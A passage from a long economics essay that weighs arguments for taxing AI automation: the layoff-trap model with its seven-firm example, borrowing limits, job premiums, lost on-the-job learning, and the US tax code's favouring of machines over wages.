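The second term is the saving in wages, the third is the firm's equal share of the sector's lost sales, and the last is the total cost of integration, which rises faster as the firm moves on to harder jobs. When one firm automates one more job, the average ā rises by only a seventh of the increase in its own share. The extra job therefore adds s − ℓ/N − k·a to its profit, and the firm stops when that reaches zero, at a = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms automated together, ā would rise as much as a. An extra job at each firm would then add only s − ℓ − k·a to each firm's profit, and their joint profit would peak at a = (s − ℓ)/k.

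Automating a job saves the firm $35,000 before integration costs and reduces the sector's sales by $17,500, of which the firm itself loses $2,500. The firm therefore automates every job it can integrate for less than $32,500, which is 65% of them. If it counted the whole $17,500 loss, it would automate only the 35% of jobs that cost less than $17,500 to integrate. The gap between the two thresholds is the $15,000 in sales that the other six firms lose for each automated job. A tax of that amount, ℓ(1 − 1/N) or 0.30 of a wage here, makes the firm take their loss into account.

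Competition widens the gap. A single firm with no rivals would bear the full loss of sales and automate only 35% of its jobs, while a firm among thousands would ignore the loss and automate 70%. Foresight does not help, because a rival's layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whatever that firm does. Automating 65% of its jobs is therefore its best choice whether or not the others hold back.

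Suppose each of the seven firms starts with 100 jobs, and people other than the sector's workers spend $50 million a year on its product, in line with the figure Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use.

| Jobs automated at each firm | Profit per firm | Workers' total income, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.64 million | 100% |
| 35, best for the firms jointly | $4.95 million | 75.5% |
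| 65, what competition produces | $4.72 million | 54.5% |

Owners lose $225,000 per firm compared with joint restraint, which is under 5% of their profit, and they still do slightly better than if nobody had automated. Workers lose far more. The trap in this example is therefore mild for owners, whose losses are supposed to prove that it exists, though it would be deeper if AI saved less. If AI cost $40,000 a job and integration were free, each firm would save $10,000 a job, bear $2,500 of the damage it caused, and automate everything. Because all seven firms would do the same, each would end up $7,500 a job worse off than before.

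### Other remedies in the same model

Retraining helps by raising the income replacement rate, so each layoff leads to fewer lost sales. At a rate of 100%, the gap between 65 and 35 closes. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, firms would automate too little, since each would capture only a seventh of the extra sales, and the tax would have to become a subsidy. A rate below 100% only narrows the gap. At 60%, the rate for the bookkeeper who finds a $30,000 job, firms would automate 67 jobs in 100 when 50 would be best for them.

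A basic income doesn't reduce the incentive to automate in the model. Everybody receives the same payment, employed or not, so it adds a fixed sum to the sector's sales. A firm deciding whether to automate another job still weighs the same $35,000 saving against the same integration cost and $2,500 share of lost sales. Higher profits may even draw in new firms, which would leave each firm with a smaller share of the loss and less reason to hold back.

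Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, objected that this conclusion is built into the definition. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues that a guaranteed income would let people retrain, hold out for a better job or start a business, and so raise the income replacement rate. He is right about the definition, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn against treating the result as a verdict on every kind of basic income. But he still needs evidence that a guaranteed income would raise the replacement rate. He cites research by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that Alaska's yearly dividend did not change overall employment and slightly raised part-time work. That eases the worry that people would give up work, but it is little evidence that a payment helps a dismissed bookkeeper get back to $50,000. Santens also rejects the comparison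 with pollution. He thinks the harm comes from the rule that people need a job to have an income, and he wants automation to go as fast as it safely can. He would fund a basic income with taxes on automation, land and financial transactions. He would also require public companies to issue new shares, about 1.5% a year, to a national wealth fund that would pay dividends to everyone.

A profit tax doesn't change how many jobs a firm automates, because the number that gives the largest profit before tax also gives the largest profit after tax.

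Giving workers shares in the firm slightly restrains automation, because workers spend part of their dividends in the sector. Even if workers received every dollar of profit, firms would automate 61 jobs in 100 instead of 65, since half of the money would leave the sector. No firm would do this voluntarily, because each dollar of profit it gave to workers would bring back only about 7 cents in its own sales.

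The remaining option is an agreement among the firms. If all seven promise to automate only 35 jobs each, a firm that breaks the promise and automates 65 gains $225,000, while each of the other six loses $75,000. Every firm has the same incentive to break the promise, and if all do, each ends up $225,000 worse off than under the agreement. A partial pact does not solve the problem, because if six firms sign, they will settle on 40 jobs each while the seventh automates 65. Firms also cannot easily check how much their rivals have automated, and they cannot quickly undo their own automation to punish a firm that breaks the agreement. A tax authority could check more easily because it can demand payroll and purchasing records, although it would still have to decide what counts as an automated job.

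The tax helps owners only if they get the money back. If the state keeps the $525,000 it raises from each firm, profit falls to $4.42 million, which is less than firms earn in the untaxed race. A refund that does not depend on how much a firm automates brings profit up to the full $4.95 million. If the state instead pays $15,000 to each of the 35 displaced workers, workers' total income rises to 86% of its starting level, and profit comes to about $4.69 million after they spend half of the payments in the sector. Owners are then $37,500 per firm worse off than with no tax. That loss is small compared with the workers' gain, but it is a transfer that owners would have a reason to oppose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that spending the revenue on retraining could shrink the required tax over time, as more displaced workers recover their incomes.

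### When full automation is best for firms too

This case for the tax depends on firms automating some jobs that they would be jointly better off not automating. If AI improves enough, there may be no such jobs. For example, if the cost of integrating AI into the hardest job fell from $50,000 to under $17,500, automating all 100 jobs would maximise the firms' joint profit, even after counting every dollar of lost sales. The untaxed outcome would already be the best one for firms, so there would be no excess automation for a tax to correct. Workers' income would still have fallen to 30% of its starting level.

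Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this. They describe the remaining problem as one of distribution and prefer to address it with a profit tax that funds a basic income, although that combination achieves nothing during the transition. After the transition, the tax can no longer distort the choice between people and machines, and households would spend part of the money on the firms' products. If AI takes over nearly all work soon, the model therefore offers little support for an automation tax, except as a temporary measure. The case is strongest for AI that is good enough to replace people at a profit but still hard to fit into a business.

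### Lost money and lost goods

In the basic model, the seven firms make the same quantity of goods however many jobs they automate. When spending falls, the price falls too, so buyers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the loss from automation as deadweight, meaning that nobody gains what the losers lose, but they measure it by adding up only wages and profits, which leaves out the buyers' gain from lower prices.

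The table below shows where the money goes as each of the seven firms increases its automated jobs from 35 to 65. It assumes that the $15,000 a displaced worker still receives is pay from a new job for work worth that amount.

| Item | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Displaced workers' lost pay | −$7.35 million |
| Firms' wage saving after paying for AI | +$7.35 million |
| Firms' integration costs | −$5.25 million |
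| Firms' lost sales revenue | −$3.68 million |
| Buyers' saving from lower prices | +$3.68 million |
| Total | −$5.25 million |

Workers and owners together lose about $8.9 million, but buyers gain $3.7 million of it through a price effect like that of the closed bakery. The remaining $5.25 million is a real loss. It comes from spending more to automate 210 jobs than the freed workers can produce elsewhere, not from the effect the argument is named after. Automating one of these jobs costs $15,000 for AI and, on average, $25,000 for integration. Spending $40,000 to free a worker makes sense only if she can produce more than that elsewhere, and here she produces $15,000. Firms do it anyway because she costs them $50,000 and, in the basic model, her wage cannot fall.

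Opponents of the tax already concede that replacing a worker wastes resources when she has no good alternative and her pay does not adjust. The example therefore gives a reason to restrain automation, but that reason comes from the labour market. The size of the proposed tax depends on the share of her pay that she used to spend in the sector, but that share has no bearing on the real loss. A tax designed to prevent the loss would depend on the gap between her wage and what she could produce elsewhere.

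Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test what happens when wages do fall. With pay at $30,000, the firms in the example would automate 27 jobs in 100 when 9 would be best for them, a smaller gap than before. The gap closes completely only if wages drop to around the cost of the AI, which minimum wages prevent and which would impoverish the people who kept their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right that few governments would call this a cure, but flexible pay does weaken the argument about customers while making workers poorer.

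Measuring in money leads to odd conclusions when AI is very good. Suppose AI cost nothing and needed no integration. Each automated job would save the firm $50,000, cost a worker $35,000 and cut the sector's sales by $17,500. Wages and profits together would fall by $2,500, so someone who valued both equally would reject an AI that made the same goods for free and left the worker able to produce something else. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of this. When they let AI produce more per job than a person does, the rate of automation that is best for the firms jointly does not change, because their revenue depends on how much customers spend, not on how much output customers get for it. They note that their measure understates what people gain from the extra output.

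Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, modelled automation in an economy where prices and wages adjust until everything sells, so spending cannot fall short. Automation can still leave households consuming less when the productivity gain is weak, old equipment loses its value, low-paid workers find it harder to move into skilled work and few people own the firms that benefit. With the opposite assumptions, consumption rises. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the border between these two outcomes. A May 2026 version was titled *The Demand Externality of Automation*. The July version drops that phrase, and in it Bayraktar stresses that ranking the outcomes does not show that any of them is inefficient. That would require showing separately that price changes interact with some missing market,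 such as insurance against losing a skill.

### What owners do with the money

The assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector looks extreme, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it. If owners spent half their profits there, as workers do with their wages, each firm would act as though it had three rivals instead of six and would automate 61 jobs in 100. The best joint figure would stay at 35, because money paid for AI and integration would still leave the sector.

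A model of one sector cannot show where that money goes next. If owners spend it on yachts and restaurants, those businesses hire people, and sales have moved from one set of firms to another. In an appendix, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this will not help the firms that sell to ordinary households. Rich people already have the groceries and appliances they want, so their extra income goes to luxuries and savings. A maker of cheap furniture also cannot quickly switch to yachts, because its factories, brand and staff suit its present business. Both points seem plausible and explain why particular firms would suffer. But they do not show a loss to the whole economy if the luxury businesses employ the people who were laid off.

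If owners save more of each dollar than workers do, moving income from workers to owners increases the supply of money to lend. Ordinarily interest rates then fall until somebody borrows the extra money to build a house or expand a business, and total spending recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that in such an economy the lost demand affects others only through prices, which under standard theory does not justify a corrective tax.

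Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas name two conditions that would make the harm real: interest rates are already close to zero and cannot fall far enough, or displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. The second condition belongs to a separate literature, in which Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show that automation can be inefficient even for a firm with no rivals. The case about lost customers therefore rests mainly on the first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the interest-rate condition as an argument that their result is robust, since their one-period model has no interest rate. The tax of $15,000 a job comes from that model, and the same formula may not give the right rate in an economy where interest rates are stuck at zero. The paper's opening summary is much less guarded, saying that no market force can remove the excess automation and that a tax can.

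### What a central bank can offset

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, put the same externality into a model with a central bank. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save much of their income, and a larger share of it as they get richer. Progress in AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%.

If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, the economy slumps. Since workers spend exactly what they earn, capital's income has to equal what the owners spend plus what firms invest, and that total does not change if the interest rate stays the same. Capital's income used to be 40% of output and is now 43%, so output has to shrink to 40/43 of its old level, a fall of 7%, and firms that automated to increase their sales can end up selling less.

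If the central bank instead cuts rates enough to keep everybody employed, output eventually rises by 10%. Workers' consumption drops at first, because their share of income falls before firms have built the equipment that makes the economy richer, but it later rises above its starting level. The same technology produces a slump or a boom depending on policy, and Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting the slump.

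They see two limits on what the central bank can do. Automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages have to fall through rising prices, and the bank must choose between inflation and unemployment. Later, once the investment boom ends, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. In their simulation the return on bonds starts at about half a percent, so the bank soon cuts its rate to zero and can do no more. An economy that starts with higher rates has more room to cut.

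Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, and in their model the owners of capital pay for it. This lowers the cost of hiring, which restrains prices, and gives money to people who will spend it. They assume the subsidy is too small to change which jobs firms automate, so it restores spending without reducing automation. A larger subsidy would limit automation, as the automation tax does. In the seven-firm example, paying $15,000 for each job that a person still does would also stop each firm at 35 automated jobs, but it would cost $975,000 per firm, whereas the tax raises $525,000.

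### A slump that firms could leave together

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, every firm wants to automate regardless of what the others do, so the tax has to stay for as long as the problem lasts. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reach a different result for local service businesses such as law practices and design studios. These firms all use AI already, and they choose whether to keep a team of specialists to work with it or replace them with it.

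A team of specialists improves a firm's service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, but the team's salaries are a fixed cost. Suppose a team costs $600,000 a year and raises the amount the firm keeps from 50 to 80 cents per dollar of sales. The team is then worth having if annual sales exceed $2 million. Suppose also that workers spend half their pay at local firms, that profits and AI fees leave the region, and that dismissed specialists find no other local work. If every firm keeps its team, each sells $2.15 million and makes $1.12 million. A single firm that dismissed its team would make only $1.075 million, so it keeps the team. If every firm automates, each loses $300,000 of sales and makes $925,000. A firm that then rebuilt its team alone would make only $880,000, so no firm does.

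Whether firms keep their teams or automate them away, the situation sustains itself, and the firms prefer the first. A firm that expects the others to keep their teams wants to keep its own, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma and the remedy can be temporary. Banerjee and Wang propose a charge on firms that have automated, paid directly to firms that keep their teams. It costs the public nothing and ends once the teams are back. They compare it to California's rules on electric cars, under which carmakers that sell too few buy credits from those that sell more. If most teams have already gone, rebuilding them may cost more than it is worth, in which case the best policy is to let automation continue.

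Local ownership of firms does not remove the trap, since payments to the AI supplier leave the region either way. The regional argument is stronger than the national one because a central bank sets one interest rate for a whole country and cannot cut it for a single city. However, the AI supplier's staff and shareholders receive the fees elsewhere, so a loss for the region is not necessarily a loss for the country.

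Other extensions leave the original tax for lost customers unchanged. In the model in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), automation erodes the skills of a firm's workers, which makes it harder for those who lose their jobs to find new ones. The firm itself bears the loss from this erosion.

### What has appeared so far

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the trap's effects would require layoffs on a scale and at a speed not yet seen, and that they are identifying a vulnerability, not diagnosing a crisis. They point to early figures that they consider consistent with strain on consumers. In the first quarter of 2026, business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to American growth, and in March the personal saving rate fell to 3.6%.

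These figures are at least as consistent with the objection. When an economy invests its extra savings, investment grows while consumption slows, and a falling saving rate means that households are spending a larger share of their income. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, concluded in 2026 that the AI boom had so far supported total demand. It also warned that AI affects supply and demand at once, which makes it harder for central banks to judge the state of the economy. However, the boom supports demand largely through building, and Fornaro and Wolf expect the shortage of demand to appear after the investment boom ends.

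Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing for their trap by looking for falling profits across an industry that is laying off staff. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, at least for a while, so such a fall would be hard to explain without something like the trap. They expect to find it first where many small rivals compete. They propose looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where regulators already collect data on both automation and revenue.

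## The case that firms ignore harm to workers: borrowing limits, lost job premiums and lost training

In the layoff trap, a firm ignores the harm its decision does to its rivals. In other economists' models, firms ignore harm to workers, even without a shortage of customers. These models build on a weakness in the price-effect objection, which assumes that people can borrow, insure themselves and bargain over pay.

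### When price effects stop cancelling out

The general result comes from *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986), which showed that when some markets are missing, or some people lack information that others have, gains and losses through prices no longer cancel out. A government can then almost always find taxes that make some people better off and nobody worse off, even if it cannot supply the missing market. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) had already made the point about missing insurance.

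Suppose a tax leads a few firms in a city to put off buying AI bookkeeping for a year, which raises bookkeepers' pay by $1,000 that year. Fewer of them leave the trade, so more compete for jobs the next year, and their pay that year is $1,100 lower than it would have been without the tax. Their employers pay $1,000 more in the first year and $1,100 less in the second, so the whole change is a price effect.

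Suppose delaying automation gives each bookkeeper $1,000 more now but $1,100 less next year. If everyone could borrow at 5%, she could get $1,000 from a bank now and repay $1,050 next year, so the delay would cost her $50 and her employer would gain the same $50. But suppose banks refuse to lend to people whose trade is disappearing, and a bookkeeper with rent due would give up as much as $1,400 next year to have $1,000 now. The delay then leaves her $300 better off in next year's money, and her employer still gains $50. If the firms that waited lost less than $50 in savings for each bookkeeper, employers could compensate those firms and still come out ahead.

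The delay works like a loan from employers to their staff, made through higher wages at first and repaid through lower wages later. An employer acting alone could not safely offer it, because a bookkeeper could take the higher pay and leave before the year of lower pay.

*The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) used the result to reassess the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. The price-effect objection depends on that theorem. But the result alone does not show that automation is the right thing to tax. Someone who uses it to defend an automation tax still has to name the missing market and estimate the loss it causes.

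### Workers who cannot borrow while they change jobs

In *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), the missing market is credit. Firms in the model can automate one of two occupations, which lowers pay in that occupation. Its workers must wait for a chance to move to the other occupation, and some spend time unemployed or retraining before they get there. Once they move, they produce less than the workers already there, because part of their skill does not transfer. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers, as studies of real displaced workers also find. People who expect their income to recover would normally borrow to get through the bad years, but these workers cannot.

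In the model, the gains from automation arrive slowly, because output rises as workers move into jobs where they are more useful. Firms compare early costs with later gains using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of cash. A displaced worker values a dollar in the early years much more than that rate implies. Firms therefore automate faster than they would if they weighed her early losses as heavily as she does.

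The case for the tax requires both obstacles. If workers could change occupation instantly, any loss of pay would be permanent, so a loan would not help them. If they could borrow freely, a slow move would not leave them short of money. The case lasts only until workers have moved.

Diamond and Mirrlees did not think that a lack of credit justified taxing production, but the government in their model can top up a displaced worker's pay directly. Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government cannot target payments so precisely, which leaves it with cruder tools such as controlling the pace of automation.

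They fitted a larger version of the model to the American economy from 1980, when routine jobs made up 56% of employment. Without a tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best tax on investment in automation lengthens this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

| Group | Change in welfare, as a share of consumption |
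|---|---|
| Workers who start in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers who start in other occupations | −0.19% |
| People who start work later | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

The overall gain of 0.20% is small, worth $80 a year to a household that spends $40,000, and two of the three groups lose. In the simpler model, a government can help displaced workers without hurting anyone else only by combining the tax with programmes that influence when people change occupation. A draft of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times the published figure, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the model is built.

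### Loans and wage supplements instead

Beraja and Zorzi accept that a tax on automation is not the best remedy in principle. Payments that fully supported displaced workers through their years of low income would remove the reason for the tax. They doubt that a government could make such payments, because it would have to know whom automation had displaced and when each person needed the money.

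They also consider having the government borrow on everyone's behalf, paying out money now and recovering it through later taxes. They argue that these taxes would discourage work, might leave other households short of cash and could push the poorest into default.

Another option is a wage supplement like those in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for Americans who lose work to imports. To help displaced workers as much as the automation tax does, the government would have to give each of them $19,116 on average, or about 29% of a year's average pay. This would cost roughly $1.1 trillion, compared with the $551 million Congress gave Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. If the government also took $4,615 from each worker in the other occupations, which would hurt them as much as the tax does, the budget would still be about $923 billion short.

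These figures are a fair argument against wage supplements but a weaker one against loans. A government can lend to people without knowing why they lost their jobs, because the shortage of credit is the same whether machines or imports replaced them. Beraja and Zorzi write that their mechanism could also apply to offshoring. The comparison between machines and imports that Summers used against Gates therefore holds in their argument, which supports slowing both.

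They also allow for alternatives to a net tax. They note that American tax rules already favour automation, so cutting those subsidies for a time would slow it too. South Korea made such a cut when it reduced a tax credit. Firms that automate could instead owe severance pay to the workers they displace.

The borrowing-limit argument may fit AI less well than it fits robots. Beraja and Zorzi expect language-processing AI to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or drivers. But the case for a tax would be stronger if AI widened pay gaps quickly. In their experiments, the gain from the tax was larger when the pay gap between occupations opened faster than it had since 1980.

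### Jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere

The bookkeeper earns $50,000, and her next best job pays $30,000. The $20,000 difference is her job premium, which economists call a rent. Employers may pay a premium because it discourages slacking, a union bargained for it, or licensing rules limit who can do the work. Extra pay for danger or rare skills does not count as a premium, because it compensates for risk or reflects scarcity.

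A job premium can lead a firm to automate even when this makes society worse off, as it did with the seven firms. If the AI service cost $40,000 a year instead of $15,000, the firm would save $10,000 by switching, but the economy would lose $10,000 because the bookkeeper's work elsewhere is worth only $30,000. The firm would gain and the economy would lose at any AI price between $30,000 and $50,000.

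Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but saves them little. Lost job premiums do the most damage with this kind of automation, because most of what the firm saves is money that a worker loses.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add that firms gain most from automating the jobs with the highest premiums, so those jobs tend to go first. They compared 500 groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, pay dropped by about 16% in the lower-paid part of the group and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, where premiums would be expected.

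They checked this against more direct signs of a premium, such as how much pay people lose when laid off and how rarely they quit. Automation moved workers out of jobs that people rarely quit, which suggests that the higher pay did more than make up for bad conditions. Estimates of the average premium in automated jobs range from 19% to 45%, with a central estimate of 35%.

To see how much a premium of this size matters, suppose a displaced worker's next job pays $100, and a machine does her old job for 30% less than she was paid.

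| Premium | Old pay | Firm's saving | Worker's lost premium | Gain to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120 | $36.00 | $20 | $16.00 |
| 35% | $135 | $40.50 | $35 | $5.50 |
| 50% | $150 | $45.00 | $50 | −$5.00 |

At the central estimate, the lost premium cancels 86% of the saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo's full model, which also accounts for displaced workers competing for other people's jobs, gives a similar result. In that model, cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but lost premiums reduced the net gain to 0.3%. If the premium is 20%, its loss cancels about 60% of the saving.

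In the model, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups of workers, and lost premiums account for about a fifth of that. Automation lowered the real pay of men without a college degree by 8%, but would have lowered it by 2.4% if there had been no premiums to lose.

The productivity result depends on the 30% saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo took that figure from studies of industrial robots and applied it to every kind of automation because they had no detailed data on the others. Suppose the machine in the table cut the cost of the job by 70%, as the AI service does for the bookkeeper's firm. The saving on a $135 job would then be $94.50, and a $35 premium would cancel only 37% of it. This argument for a tax therefore gets weaker as AI replaces people more cheaply.

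The result also assumes that premiums do not adjust. Otherwise a bookkeeper whose work a machine could do for $40,000 could keep her job by agreeing to work for $39,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo recognise that some kinds of bargaining would prevent the waste, but they take the movement of workers out of high-premium jobs as evidence that such deals often fail.

### A tax or a subsidy for high-premium jobs

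Acemoglu and Restrepo do not recommend a tax in the paper, but one is easy to work out. Charging the firm the $20,000 premium for each bookkeeping job it removed would make it compare the cost of AI with $30,000 instead of $50,000. The firm would then keep the bookkeeper if the AI service cost $40,000 but still replace her if it cost $15,000.

A wage subsidy for high-premium jobs would act more directly than a tax on automation. In the model, firms hire too few people into these jobs even where no machine can do the work, because the premium makes the workers look more expensive than they are. A subsidy would encourage hiring as well as discourage wasteful automation, while a tax would only discourage the automation. But the subsidy would be politically difficult because the money would go to employers of relatively well-paid workers, and technically difficult because the state would have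 to separate premiums from extra pay for dangerous work, which is desirable to automate.

Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, would cover part of the bookkeeper's $20,000 loss. It would not change what the firm saves by replacing her, so the wasteful switches would continue. A loan would help even less, because her pay will not recover.

### Tasks that juniors learn from

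A junior lawyer who reviews contracts is also learning to be a senior lawyer. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models workers who build up skill by doing tasks and then become managers. Managers use their skill, with the help of technology, to create new tasks. Cheaper AI therefore takes over existing tasks that juniors learn from, but it also helps managers create new ones for juniors to learn from.

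The usual objection, associated with the economist Gary Becker, is that trainees can pay for what they learn by accepting lower wages. If so, a firm that automates junior work gives up cheap labour, and so has a reason to take the lost learning into account. Afrouzi and colleagues assume that trainees cannot pay in this way. The skills are useful across the whole industry, so a firm that teaches them gains little from it later. Each firm also employs many juniors, so one junior's offer to work for less will not change its plans for all of them.

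How fast people learn depends on how many kinds of task are left to them. The model's equation is

φ = δ(f − τ)

where φ is the yearly growth of a worker's skill, f is the number of kinds of task, τ is the number that technology does, and δ is the learning from each remaining task. The invented figures below set δ at 0.05% a year.

| | High learning | Low learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 120 | 90 |
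| Done by AI | 60 | 70 |
| Left to people | 60 | 20 |
| Growth in skill per year | 3% | 1% |
| Skill gained after 20 years | 81% | 22% |

Either outcome can sustain itself with the same AI at the same price. When juniors learn quickly, they stay in junior work longer, because more experience will make them much better managers. Skilled juniors are then plentiful and an hour of skilled work is cheap, so firms automate less. These juniors also become good managers, who create new tasks. When there is little to learn, people move into management early and with little skill. Junior workers become scarce and expensive, which gives firms more reason to automate, and the weak managers create few new tasks.

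Cheaper AI speeds up learning in an economy that is in the high-learning outcome. In the low-learning outcome it reduces learning further, possibly to zero, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. Firms earn about the same profits in both outcomes, so they have little reason to try to leave the low-learning one, and workers bear nearly all of the loss. If people learn little on the job to begin with, the model has only one outcome and no trap.

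### Taxing one use of AI and subsidising the other

Afrouzi and colleagues recommend a tax on the profits that firms make from automated tasks and a subsidy for what firms spend on creating new ones. Both have the same rate:

T = 1 − (1 − κ)^(η − 1)

Here κ is the value of learning that firms ignore, as a share of a worker's wage, and η measures how easily buyers switch between products. In the paper's numerical example η is 4, so if κ were 10%, T would be about 27%. A firm would pay 27% of its profit on automated tasks in tax, and the state would refund 27% of the firm's spending on managers and the technology they use. Unlike an ordinary profit tax, this one affects the choice between people and machines, because it exempts profits from tasks that people do.

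They warn against taxing the technology as a whole. Such a tax would slow the automation of junior work, but it would also make it more expensive for managers to create new tasks, and learning could end up slower than before. A token or compute tax would have this problem, since the same AI service can draft a contract in place of a junior or help a partner develop a new line of advice. But their preferred policy requires the tax authority to distinguish those uses inside a firm, which is even harder than deciding which machines count as robots.

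A simpler alternative is to subsidise junior wages, which would encourage firms to leave tasks with people and to create more of them. Afrouzi and colleagues rank this above a tax on automation alone. They rank it below their own combination because it would also lead firms to produce too much of whatever juniors make. Subsidising courses would not address the problem in this model, because people learn only by doing the work. Loans might help in a related model by Enrique Ide, which they discuss. In that model, trainees could in principle pay for training by accepting lower wages, but they cannot afford to, and a floor under their pay limits how far wages can fall.

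The figures behind the trap are illustrative, and Afrouzi and colleagues leave to later research the question of how close any real economy is to one. They cite falling entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and an experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI picked up fewer skills. Both findings suggest that AI can interfere with learning, but neither shows that an economy has two possible outcomes. The proof about the tax and subsidy establishes that the best outcome is possible under the policy, but not that an economy already in the trap would leave it.

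### Fewer learners without a market failure

Automation of junior work can shrink an economy even when every market works. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model workers who can borrow freely and who choose between a job that needs no experience and a career that starts with low-paid junior work. When automating junior tasks saves firms very little, it lowers junior pay and raises senior pay by the same amount. Someone starting out who loses $1,000 now and gains $1,000 in twenty years is worse off, because at 2% interest the later sum is worth only $673 today. Some people therefore choose the job that needs no experience, so the economy has fewer experienced workers and long-run output falls. If automation saves a lot, the direct gain in productivity outweighs this effect and output rises.

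Yet no policy can prevent the fall without hurting somebody. People who are already senior when the technology arrives get the higher senior pay without ever having accepted the lower junior pay, so a tax that kept the technology out would hurt them. A government might still want to intervene out of fairness between generations, but it could not claim to be correcting an inefficiency.

Asriyan and colleagues find signs of this in US data on industrial robots. In industries where robots mainly replaced junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce grew older and the pay gap between young and old workers widened. In their model, robots with realistic cost savings still raise total output, including what people produce outside paid work. But so many people leave the labour force that growth in measured GDP almost disappears.

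A shrinking supply of juniors fits both this model and the human-capital trap, so we cannot tell from hiring figures alone whether a tax would correct an inefficiency. The models differ on whether juniors can get training by accepting lower pay. Afrouzi and colleagues assume they cannot, which is doubtful in law firms and hospitals, because these recruit trainees in groups and can pay a whole intake less in return for teaching it. The assumption is more plausible in an office where nobody planned the training and people learned the business by doing routine work that the firm now gives to software.

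## Two cases that need no externality: a biased tax code and wider wage gaps

The layoff trap and the models of borrowing limits, job premiums and lost training all depend on harm that a firm ignores when it decides to automate. Two other arguments for a tax need no such harm. The first is that the state taxes wages more heavily than machines, which encourages firms to replace people, and a tax on automation would offset this. The second is that a government trying to narrow pay gaps can do so more efficiently if it also taxes the machines that hold down low pay. Under Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem, a government should leave firms' choice of machines alone, but each argument rests on one of the theorem's conditions failing.

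### How the state taxes a wage and a machine

An American firm that pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year also pays $3,825 in payroll tax. The bookkeeper pays the same amount out of her salary, plus income tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) put the two halves of the payroll tax together at 15.3% and the average income tax at about 10% for workers below the top 5% of earners. With a small adjustment for benefits such as health insurance, they estimate that tax takes 25.5% of what an employer spends on labour. Including the public benefits that people lose when they find work raises the estimate to 33.5%.

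Firms pay no payroll tax on a machine, and the tax on the profit it earns depends on when they can deduct its price. Suppose a company pays 21% tax on profits and buys a $10,000 machine, which brings in $11,000 a year later and then wears out. If the company deducts the price when the machine wears out, it pays tax on the $1,000 gain, which cuts its return from 10% to 7.9%. If it deducts the price on the day of purchase, it saves $2,100 in tax, so the machine's net cost is $7,900. A year later it pays 21% of the $11,000 and keeps $8,690, which is 10% more than $7,900, so the tax has not reduced its return. If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the tax can become a subsidy.

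From 2002, Congress repeatedly let firms deduct more of the price of equipment and software immediately, and the 2017 tax reform let them deduct all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax on income from equipment and software, including what shareholders pay, was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the reform. Quicker deductions explain about half of the fall before 2017. Congress let the deduction shrink after 2022 and restored it in full in 2025.

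The gap between the two taxes wastes resources when it changes whether somebody works. Suppose a bookkeeper near retirement would keep working for $37,250 a year in take-home pay, but no less. With a 25.5% tax, her employer has to spend $50,000 for her to receive that much. If an untaxed AI service does the job for $45,000, the firm switches and saves $5,000, but the treasury loses $12,750, so the firm and the treasury together are $7,750 worse off. The bookkeeper loses nothing, because she was only just willing to work.

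The state causes this loss by taxing her wage. Without the tax, the firm could keep her for $37,250 and would turn down the AI service. Factory smoke, by contrast, does its damage under any tax system.

### Rebalancing the two taxes

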